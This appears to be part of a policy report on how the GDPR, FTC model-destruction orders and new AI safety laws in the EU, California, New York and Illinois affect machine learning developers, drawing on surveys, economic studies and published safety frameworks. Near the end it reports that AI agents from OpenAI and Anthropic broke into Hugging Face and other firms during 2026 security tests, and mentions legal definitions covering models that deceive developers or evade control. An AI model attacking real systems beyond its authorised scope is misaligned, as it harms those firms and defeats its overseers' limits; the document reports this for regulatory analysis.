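The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has gone further than European authorities in one respect. It has ordered companies to destroy models that they built with data they should not have had. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the rule that wrongdoers must give up their profits. The first such order, in 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, which was already bankrupt. Three later ones were against companies that were still operating:

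| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app used face recognition on most users by default and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and all face recognition models trained on users' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | Their diet app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The children's data and any models built with it |
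| Rite Aid, 2023 | The pharmacy chain's face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The photos and any models or algorithms derived from them |

These are level 4 changes. They also avoid the European dispute over whether weights contain personal data. The Everalbum order covered any model the company had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' photos, so the FTC only had to know what the company had trained it on. EU authorities can also order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model, but none is publicly known to have done so.

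The orders disrupted the companies less than the word "destroy" suggests. Everalbum had closed its photo app in 2020 and continued as Paravision, selling face recognition to other businesses. It told reporters that its latest model, released before the FTC announced the settlement, used none of the app's data. The order therefore removed older models that the company had already replaced. Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition in 2020, three years before its order, and had bought the technology from outside suppliers. It had to instruct them to delete what they had derived from its photos. WW also paid $1.5 million. The public documents do not describe any particular Kurbo model, so the company may have had little to delete.

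All three companies agreed to their orders in settlements, so no court ruled on how far the FTC's power extends. None of them had trained a large general-purpose model, and a developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on one would be much more likely to fight an order.

The Everalbum case also contains a small sign of European law's influence. In May 2018, the month the GDPR began to apply, the company started asking users in the EU and three American states whether they wanted face recognition. It left the feature on for everyone else. This is a level 2 change, and the three states had biometric laws of their own, but the timing and the choice of places are hard to explain without the GDPR.

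The FTC checks deletion mainly by requiring the companies to state in writing, under penalty of perjury, that they have destroyed the models. Breaking an order can also lead to large civil penalties, so a company has good reason to tell the truth. Rite Aid also had to pay for independent reviews, but these concerned its information security programme. The FTC has not published any technical check that the models are gone.

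To check that a company had deleted the photos and the old model, an inspector could compare the files on its servers with the records of each training run, or test the replacement model on some of the deleted photos. If the replacement recognised the people in those photos much better than similar strangers, it probably learned from their photos or from the old model. Neither test would find a copy saved elsewhere.

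## Measured effects on developers, firms and patents

Authorities have issued orders to only a handful of AI developers. Any wider effect of the GDPR on machine learning would have come mostly from companies that acted without an order, and those companies rarely publish what they changed. Researchers have tried to find out by asking developers about their work and by comparing the records of European firms with those of similar firms elsewhere.

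### Small companies that noticed little

For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people at organisations that researchers usually overlook, including start-ups, two listed companies and a city's analytics office. All 17 used machine learning or directed its use, and several of the organisations had fewer than 15 employees. One standard question was how the GDPR or other data legislation had affected them.

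Eight interviewees said that such laws had not substantively changed their work. But three of them said they complied with the GDPR by not collecting data that identified people, which they could do because they ran platforms. The GDPR may have had an effect at level 2 that they did not consider substantive, or they may never have needed the data. Other complaints were minor, such as slower responses from servers in Europe.

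The exception was a listed shopping company, which put more than six months of engineering time into changing how it handled data. Its data engineer found deletion requests irritating but thought the company had gained from the work because it now understood its own data better. The change was large, but it is also at level 2.

Nobody in the sample worried about having to explain automated decisions, although many used models whose inner workings they could not see. One consulting company offered its clients explanations based on Shapley values to win their trust, but the clients did not know how to read the numbers. No one had considered whether a deletion request should affect a model already trained on the data.

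Hopkins and Booth do not say which countries the companies were in, so the GDPR may not have applied to all of them. An American start-up without European customers would be expected to report no effect. A small company may also not know what the law requires of it. But people who want to impress an interviewer do not usually say that a privacy law had no effect on them, so the eight answers are probably sincere.

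### What happens to a deletion request

*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU, held between April and December 2025. The GDPR clearly applied to them. Ten worked with data or models in industries such as banking, retail and health, and four had legal or compliance roles at audit firms. Most said that outside pressure, such as audits and the fear of fines, drove their compliance work. An analyst at a transport company with 500 to 1,000 employees thought a big fine could bankrupt it.

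The interviewees said repeatedly that they could not reliably carry a deletion through a whole machine learning system. At the bank, for example, staff can delete a borrower's row from the main table in seconds, but the credit model may already have learned from a copy of the row in last year's training set and from another column calculated with it, such as the average number of missed payments in each postcode. A data scientist who builds fraud models said that retraining to remove such traces was expensive or infeasible.

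Deletions can still reach a model. If the bank retrains every month from the main table, the next version will not learn from the deleted row, though it may still use the old postcode averages. The interviews show that companies have no dependable way to carry deletions through to their models, so in practice the right to erasure mostly changes stored records, at level 2.

Paperwork was the clearest effect the practitioners described. One, who checks models at a bank, spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report explaining the technical work in plain language. This is one person's account, and banks also answer to financial supervisors, so the GDPR may not be the main reason for the report. Others said that teams wrote documentation afterwards and that it soon went out of date. A compliance specialist described teams that felt free to do as they liked once the legal department had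 approved the first design.

The researchers also described an imaginary dataset that would improve a model but had no clear record of its origin. Several practitioners said they would refuse to use it until someone had established a legal ground. If they do this in real projects, the law affects training data (level 3). Another admitted that they might first run an experiment to see whether the data helped, knowing that this fell short of the GDPR. The admission is more credible than the refusals, because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

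### What 185 practitioners do with data

The same research group ran a larger survey, reported in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), and analysed answers from 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries. Recruitment began in November 2024 through professional contacts and online communities. The researchers asked about everyday data work, not compliance obligations, so that respondents would not feel they had to defend their employers.

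The most common reason respondents gave for dealing with problems in their data was the effect on the model's performance (68%), and the most common task was filling in missing values (66%). Privacy issues were reported as a challenge by 37%. Developers would fill in missing values under any law, so most of this work is unrelated to the GDPR.

Respondents who used privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for anonymising data, were also more likely to report unsolved privacy problems. The correlation was about 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Wang and colleagues think teams adopt the technologies where the problems are worst, so they do not conclude that the technologies fail.

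Surveyed practitioners who worked with a legal team knew of 3.8 aspects of data protection on average, compared with 1.9 for those who did not. The lawyers may have taught them, but companies that handle sensitive data are also more likely to have both lawyers and well-informed engineers. Respondents in healthcare dealt with 4.5 aspects on average and those in manufacturing with 1.8, which suggests that the type of data explains at least part of the difference. The survey describes European practice, but it can't show how much the GDPR contributed to it because it has no answers from before 2018 or from outside the EU.

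### Methods that developers know but rarely use

For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues asked 25 developers from 12 European countries more directly about protecting privacy in AI. They held the interviews between June and August 2024. Fourteen of the developers worked directly on AI systems and 11 added AI features to other products. The researchers showed them a list of protective methods, including anonymisation, differential privacy, federated learning and machine unlearning, and asked which they had used.

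Most of the developers had heard of most of the methods, but few used anything beyond basic steps such as data cleaning and anonymisation. Seven considered data cleaning the most effective protection. Nine commented on differential privacy, some with great respect, but few participants could point to a system that used it or any other advanced method. Some saw unlearning as a last resort, because a company needs it only after the damage has happened.

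The 25 developers also disagreed about which privacy risks were most urgent, ranking five kinds in 23 different orders. Six years after the GDPR began to apply, 14 of them wanted better regulations, standards or guidelines, and one complained about the lack of clear advice on what was allowed.

The study is good evidence that level 3 methods had not spread far among European developers by 2024. It is much weaker evidence about the law's effect, because Klymenko and colleagues asked which methods people used, not why. One developer recommended federated learning as a way to comply with European rules, especially for medical data, but was not describing a finished system. None of the other interviews comes closer to showing that someone chose a training method because of the law.

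Three of the six researchers work at Google, which partly funded the study and has an interest in how regulators see AI developers. But the study found low use of privacy protection, which does not flatter the industry. The researchers also sent participants the questions in advance, so they had time to read about the methods. This could have exaggerated how much participants knew, but it would not have made them use the methods less.

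### A "direct effect" in the United States

Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026), in *From Regulation to Engineering*, reach a more positive conclusion about the GDPR's influence on developers. However, they rely on answers given between March and June 2020 by 156 people in the United States who developed information systems, not machine learning in particular.

The participants rated statements on a five-point scale. Some statements concerned the GDPR's importance, such as whether colleagues discussed privacy more often since it took effect. Others concerned the employer's commitment to privacy, which the researchers call the organisational privacy climate, and the developer's own attitudes and practices. The researchers then used structural equation modelling, a method that estimates several connected relationships at once. It gave these results, where 1 would mean that two ratings rise in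 step:

- importance of the GDPR to practices: 0.695
- importance of the GDPR to privacy climate: 0.456
- privacy climate to attitudes: 0.414
- attitudes to practices: 0.353

The direct link is the 0.695. To find the strength of the indirect route, through the employer and the developer's attitudes, one multiplies the other three:

0.456 × 0.414 × 0.353 ≈ 0.067.

The direct link is therefore about ten times as strong. "Direct" means only that the link does not pass through the other two ratings, not that the law caused the practices. Developers who care about privacy, or whose employers handle a lot of personal data, may both consider the GDPR important and report good habits. All the ratings come from the same people on the same questionnaire, and Ayalon and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can say about causes.

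About 60% of the participants worked for organisations that operated only in North America. The GDPR probably did not bind most of these organisations, which makes it even harder to attribute the result to legal duties. If the law influenced these developers, it did so through its reputation or through customers' expectations.

More than half of the participants (55%) agreed that their organisation had collected less personal information since the GDPR. But 43% said that they occasionally or often collected as much as possible in case they needed it later, which data minimisation forbids. The study's measure of good practice excludes this second statement because it describes the opposite behaviour.

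Ayalon and colleagues also describe research that points the other way. Prybylo and colleagues surveyed 362 members of software teams in 23 countries and found that an organisation's culture shaped its privacy practices more than the law of its region did. In a laboratory study by Horstmann and colleagues, 30 professional developers wrote software that had to comply with the GDPR. Most of the resulting software did not comply, even though the researchers reminded participants about privacy and gave them access to an expert. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because Horstmann's team examined the software itself. It suggests that some developers fail to apply the law even when they are trying to.

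### German companies that blame the GDPR

Managers complain about the law more than developers do. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a research review by Martin and von Grafenstein published in February 2026, collects two series of surveys of German companies. In a 2024 survey by Bitkom, the digital industry's association, 52% of companies said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% in 2022 and 2023. About half of those companies said the law made it harder to train models on enough data.

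The economic research institute ZEW found a much lower figure. In its 2024 survey, 24% of firms in the information economy said that the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020. The two surveys cover the same country and year but differ by a factor of two, and the higher figure comes from an association that lobbies for the companies it surveys.

Some of Bitkom's other results are hard to believe. In 2019, 14% of the companies that answered said the GDPR had made an innovation project fail or stopped them from trying one. Each year since 2020, between 56% and 100% have said so. Companies have little incentive to tell their own association that a regulation is harmless, and managers may find it easier to blame the law than the project.

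The increase in both series is more informative than the level, because each organisation's bias probably stays similar from year to year. But many more companies began using AI over the same period, and a company that doesn't use AI has no reason to complain that a law prevents it. The rise may reflect the spread of AI as much as a stricter law. The surveys also don't show what the companies did next. Some may have removed data from a training set, and others may have abandoned the project.

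### Comparing firms with and without the law

Economists avoid the problem of opinions by using records of what firms did. Most of them use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the American trend from the European one, as in the earlier example of lenders:

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before).

For quantities that grow quickly, researchers usually put logarithms of the figures into the formula, so that it compares percentage growth. Suppose American firms double their stored data from 100 to 200 units while European firms go from 100 to 148. Then

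effect = (ln 148 − ln 100) − (ln 200 − ln 100) = ln(148/200) ≈ −0.30,

and since e^−0.30 is about 0.74, European firms store 26% less than they would have if they had grown like the American ones. They still store 48% more than before. A negative result from this method can therefore mean slower growth and need not mean that anyone deleted anything.

Researchers cannot directly test whether the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the law, but they can check whether the groups had grown at the same rate before it.

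### Data and computation in the cloud

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, applied the method to the records of one of the largest cloud computing companies, which rents storage and computers to other firms. They studied 37,304 firms from July 2015 to March 2020. To separate the groups, they kept only firms that used data centres in Europe or the United States but not both. They compared firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud computing before the law.

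Two years after the GDPR began to apply, the European firms stored about 26% less data than comparable American firms and used about 15% less computation. Before May 2018 the two groups had followed the same trend. The researchers found little sign that firms had adapted early, and cite a survey in which only 10% of firms expected to comply before the deadline. Their results were similar when they left out firms that used several cloud companies and when they looked only at start-ups, which rarely own servers, so the gap is probably not just the result of firms moving data elsewhere.

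These data are among the best available on how firms responded, but they do not show what the firms stored. The missing 26% could be training data for machine learning, or it could equally be old backups, photographs or customer emails. A bank that deleted ten years of scanned letters would store less data, and its credit model would not change. The measure of computation also includes running websites and payroll as well as training models.

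Demirer and colleagues went on to estimate how much the law had raised the cost of using data. In their model a firm combines data D and computation C, and picks the cheapest mix:

D/C = A × [(1 + τ) × price of storage / price of computation]^(−σ).

The term A varies by firm and reflects how much computation the firm's business needs. The number τ is the hidden extra cost that the GDPR adds to each unit of data, for example through security measures and access requests. The exponent σ measures how easily a firm can replace data with computation. The researchers estimated σ at between 0.32 and 0.44, which means firms cannot easily replace one with the other. They treated any change in the mix of data and computation after May 2018 that prices could not explain as the effect of τ, and estimated the average τ at about 22%. With σ at 0.4, a firm with that τ would store about 8% less data for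 each unit of computation, since 1.22^(−0.4) is about 0.92.

The effect on a firm's total costs is far smaller, because storage makes up only a small part of them:

| Industry | Estimated rise in the cost of using data | Estimated rise in all variable production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

A software firm with variable costs of €10 million would pay about €62,000 more a year, and a manufacturer of the same size about €8,000. The estimated total for all EU firms in the industries studied is €18.1 billion a year. These figures exclude fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer.

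Martin and von Grafenstein reject the study as evidence that the GDPR slowed the use of data. One of their objections is that the law regulates all processing, including computation, so there is no reason it would make storage more expensive than computing. This objection is not entirely convincing, because the costs of access requests, security and liability for data breaches all grow with the amount of data a firm keeps.

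Their other objections are stronger. The largest drop was in manufacturing, where storage was 40% lower and computation 32% lower, although manufacturers probably use less personal data than software or service companies. Investment in AI, which uses a lot of cloud computing, more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 but stagnated in Europe. Comparing the two regions before 2018 cannot rule out a boom that began on one side at about the same time as the law.

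The gap in computation is well measured, but its cause is much less certain, and the cost estimates add to the doubt. The researchers calculate that the GDPR made the combination of data and computation 3.9% more expensive, which seems a small reason for firms to use 15% less computation. Firms may have held back for reasons that a cost model does not capture, such as fear of fines or uncertainty about the rules, or the GDPR may explain only part of the gap.

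### Patents for AI that needs less data

Patents are better evidence than storage records of the kind of AI that firms develop. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries, filed between 2010 and 2021, by how much data the technology needs. They classed deep learning, which trains large neural networks, as data-intensive. The data-saving group includes systems that follow written rules, Bayesian methods that start from prior assumptions, training on synthetic data, and transfer learning, which adapts a model already trained on a related task.

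After the GDPR, applicants with more business in the EU filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones than before. Firms based in the EU accounted for most of the shift. Total AI patenting in the EU also appears to have fallen, and established companies strengthened their position. The shift toward data-saving patents is the only measurement of firms that bears on level 4, because it concerns the type of model.

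The GDPR's measured effect on AI patents is small. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, data-saving patents by EU companies rose by 1.6%, data-intensive ones fell by 1.5%, and the total fell by 1.1%. If European firms would otherwise have filed 1,000 AI patents, 870 of them data-intensive, they would have filed about 13 fewer data-intensive patents and 2 more data-saving ones. Frey and colleagues found that inventors everywhere moved strongly towards data-intensive methods over the same decade. On these figures, the GDPR slowed that movement in Europe very slightly.

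A patent also doesn't show that a firm built a working product. Firms file some patents to block competitors and never use them, and they keep other inventions secret or publish them as research. The categories are imperfect too. A company that adapts a large language model to its own customers with a few thousand examples is using transfer learning, which counts as data-saving, even though someone else trained the original model on much of the web. Total use of personal data may not fall, because the company has left the collecting to a supplier.

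In *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis at Lund University, Rydfors (2025) compared AI patents from Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands between 2011 and 2021 with those from Canada and Israel. Rydfors found no statistically significant change in the number of patents and no significant move towards data-saving fields.

The thesis contradicts Frey and colleagues less than it seems to. The number of patents in five countries varies from year to year for many reasons. A study that can only detect changes of, say, 10% or more will find no significant effect whether the true change is zero or 1.5%. The thesis is evidence against a large effect, and no patent study has found one.

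Martin and von Grafenstein cite work showing that after the GDPR, firms did more research and filed more patents in the neighbouring field of privacy-enhancing technologies, while the total number of new patents stayed the same. This suggests that the law influenced what some inventors worked on. However, the developers Klymenko and colleagues interviewed were using few of the advanced methods in 2024.

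### The evidence on innovation as a whole

Several other studies of firms found small, temporary or positive effects. Analyses of ZEW's data up to 2020 found that the GDPR did not reduce the total output of new products and processes in Germany, but firms moved slightly towards improving existing kinds of product. Sales of products new to the firm but already on the market rose by 1.8%, and sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that some of the "new" products were old ones that firms had altered to comply with the law.

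Research on 11 large American financial companies even found a benefit. Five years after the GDPR began to apply, the companies with a larger share of their business in Europe had invested more in machine learning and introduced more profitable AI products. The researchers attribute this to the law forcing companies to catalogue and standardise their data, which AI projects need anyway. The engineer at the shopping company told Hopkins and Booth much the same. But with only 11 companies, one or two unusual ones could have produced the result, and all 11 had the money to build better data systems in response to the law.

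Tracking cookies, a source of training data for advertising models, partly recovered after an initial fall. On European news sites, the average number of cookies from outside companies fell from about 87 per visit just before 25 May 2018 to about 32 just after, then rose to about 58. Researchers who studied websites more generally found that the use of outside web tools dropped by about 15% and had mostly returned to its old level by the end of 2018. A study that ended in June 2018 would therefore have overstated the law's lasting effect.

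Timing was also misleading in a widely cited study that blamed the GDPR for the disappearance of a third of the apps in Google's app store around 2018 and a halving in the number of new ones. Critics pointed out that Google was deliberately removing low-quality apps at the time, and that Apple's store showed no similar pattern. In Finland, researchers compared the GDPR with a 2020 national law on the reuse of health data and found that only the national law had reduced research using medical registers.

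Martin and von Grafenstein expected modest effects at most but concluded that the GDPR has a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe. The direct measurements they accept mostly show small effects, so their conclusion depends heavily on company surveys and on indirect evidence such as investment. After May 2018, the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 22% to 25% relative to the United States, and young companies that depended on data were affected most.

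Even if the GDPR reduced innovation, it did not necessarily change how developers build models. If an investor turns down a start-up because of legal risk, one fewer model gets built, but other companies' models stay the same. The law can therefore considerably reduce the number of European models without changing the design of any. The effect on the people whose data the start-up would have used may be good or bad, depending on who builds a similar model instead and where.

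### Records that end before ChatGPT

The main cloud data end in March 2020, the American developers' answers in June 2020, the German analysis of new products in 2020 and the patents in 2021, all before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. None of these studies could show how companies that train on text from the web responded to data protection law, although most of the regulators' work on AI since 2023 has concerned such companies.

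The effect could have grown since then. Regulators now examine training itself, as they did with Meta and X in 2024. But many companies have stopped training their own large models and pay for access to someone else's. Eleven of the 25 developers whom Klymenko and colleagues interviewed worked on adding AI to products. A team that rents a language model can remove names from what it sends to the model and filter the answers, both at level 2, but it cannot control the supplier's training data. For such teams, the GDPR can cause a change at level 3 or 4 only through their choice of supplier.

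The interviews and surveys from 2024 and 2025 cover the right period but have no comparison group. Researchers could count the email addresses and telephone numbers per million words in published training datasets from European and American developers, and check whether the gap changed after the EDPB's opinion of December 2024. This would measure level 3 directly, but the companies under investigation in Europe mostly keep their training data secret.

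## What AI safety laws require of developers

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States passed the first AI safety laws while data protection authorities were still working out how the GDPR applies to language models. The new laws address a different danger and apply to far fewer companies.

### Rare disasters and a handful of developers

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition does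 not cover a model that wrongly refuses 10,000 loans or one that prints people's phone numbers.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU threshold within a few years.

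The bank's credit model is far below both thresholds. The AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, with separate rules on matters such as data quality and human oversight. An amendment postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### The European rules

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

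The duty to reduce risks could extend to a model's weights, but the Act does not specify how to reduce them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) give the details in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

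A company that follows the chapter works through these steps before it releases a model:

1. It identifies the severe risks and writes scenarios for them.
2. It tests the model and estimates each risk.
3. It compares the results with limits it set in advance, adding a safety margin for errors in the tests.
4. It proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it holds the model back or restricts it, adds safeguards and starts again.

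Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release if untrained people can use it to complete 40% of a set of tasks related to biological weapons, and sets a margin of 15 percentage points. In the first test they complete 30%. Adding the margin gives 45%, so the developer cannot release the model. It then adds a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens and repeats the test. The result is 8%, or 23% with the margin, so the developer can release the model without changing its weights.

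In this example the developer chose the limit, the margin and the remedy, much as the bank chose the scale for its impact assessment. But Samwald and colleagues ask for more than the GDPR does. The developer must set measurable limits, justify them, and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. For each relevant test, the report includes at least five random samples of prompts and the model's answers.

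Among the chapter's examples of safeguards, filtering inputs and outputs or limiting access is level 2, cleaning the training data is level 3, and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests is level 4 because the developer deliberately alters the weights. Safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, given how the company releases the model. A filter may therefore be enough for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but a company that wants to publish the weights would have to change the model or keep the weights private.

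### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds if so, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

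SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not itself forbid releasing a dangerous model, but if a company has promised not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, that promise becomes enforceable. A company can limit its obligations by promising less, and it may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

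The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its framework duties are nearly identical, but the company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The company has 72 hours to report an incident, and it may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

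The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called the dropped duties "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. In California, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

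Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start in 2028. Under the version that the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor may see unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

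The auditor checks whether the company meets the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. If the company committed in its framework to testing whether its model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can ask to see the test. A company with a dangerous model could still pass if it committed to very little.

### Which duties reach the model

| Duty | EU | California | New York | Illinois | Level |
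|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Yes, for the AI Office | Yes, public | Yes, public | Yes, public | 1 |
| Report on each new model | To the AI Office | Public | Public | Public | 1 |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | 1 |
| Test the model | Yes | As the framework provides | As the framework provides | As the framework provides | None directly |
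| Hire outside checkers | Evaluators, with exceptions | Framework must address it | Framework must address it | Yearly audit from 2028 | None directly |
| Reduce the risk or hold the model back | Yes | If the framework promises it | If the framework promises it | If the framework promises it | 2, 3 or 4 |

The EU column combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice, so some details bind only companies that have signed the code. Testing and auditing have no level because they provide information about a model without changing it, though a bad result can lead to a change.

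The EU is the only one of the four that directly requires developers to reduce risk, and its fines are much larger. For a company with annual revenue of 10 billion, in dollars or euros, the maximum fine is 1 million (0.01% of revenue) per violation in California and 300 million (3%) in the EU.

### What the Commission can do to a model

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can ask a provider for documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model through the provider's interface or by examining the source code. It can then require the provider to correct a breach or, if the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

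Privacy teams can rarely check impact assessments by testing the system. The power to evaluate could fix this weakness, but it requires people who can run the tests. In a July 2025 statement, the experts who led the work on the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

The powers may get their first real use in a case about AI agents. During security tests in 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the episode as the first test of the Act's enforcement. The AI Office had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations as early as that month. By 6 December it had not done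 so, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was still examining the companies' answers.

Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The companies can argue that the exemption applies because they had meant to run simulations. The Commission can reply that the agents attacked real firms, and that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, including its development. If a model was already on sale, the exemption would not help its developer much.

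California's reporting rule probably did not cover the break-ins involving Anthropic's models, though they were serious enough for the EU to consider formal proceedings. The rule covers incidents involving death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, except in a test designed to elicit such deception. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged its models' behaviour reckless but found no attempt at concealment. No one is known to have died or been hurt.

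### A ban on what a system may do

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nude pictures (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Unlike the duties on frontier developers, this rule applies regardless of model size, and an operator cannot satisfy it with a risk assessment, because the service itself is illegal. Anyone can check whether an app breaks the rule by uploading a picture. The ban is therefore more like the French order on cookie buttons, which Google obeyed within months, than a duty to manage risk.

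The ban may not lead developers to change their models. An app that exists only to undress people has to close or leave the EU, but the developer of a general image generator can block such requests and check its outputs (level 2) without removing nude images from the training data (level 3) or altering the weights (level 4). Filters of this kind appeared before the ban. In January 2026, a scandal combined with older laws led X to restrict Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing. Users had made large numbers of such pictures, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation.

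In October 2025 Italy's Garante used data protection law to order the company behind Clothoff, a nudification app, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Authorities had to act against each operator separately under that law, whereas the ban applies to all of them at once. Operators outside Europe may ignore the ban, as Clearview ignored the orders to delete its photos.

### What the published frameworks contain

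The laws have already led to new documents, a clear effect at level 1. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy it had followed voluntarily since 2023. However, most large American developers had published some framework before any law required one, and SB 53 itself notes that the practice already existed.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 52%. Almost none of the 12 set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or said at what capability it would stop development. This matters under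 the state laws because a regulator cannot enforce a limit that a company never set.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on AI, reached a similar judgement in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, whose reviewers graded eight companies and gave none higher than a C+. Both assessments reflect their makers' views of what a good framework contains, and a company whose document scores low may still have good safety practices. Both also date from the month before SB 53 took effect, so they are useful mainly as a baseline. If the law improves frameworks, scores on the same criteria should rise.

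Incident reports are harder to judge because California exempts them from its public records law. The state's first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Outsiders therefore cannot yet find out how many incidents developers have reported, or whether any report led to a change.

An early dispute was about the wording of a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said the company had not put in place the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had complied. A company that writes its own rules can word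 them ambiguously and is then well placed to argue for the lenient reading.

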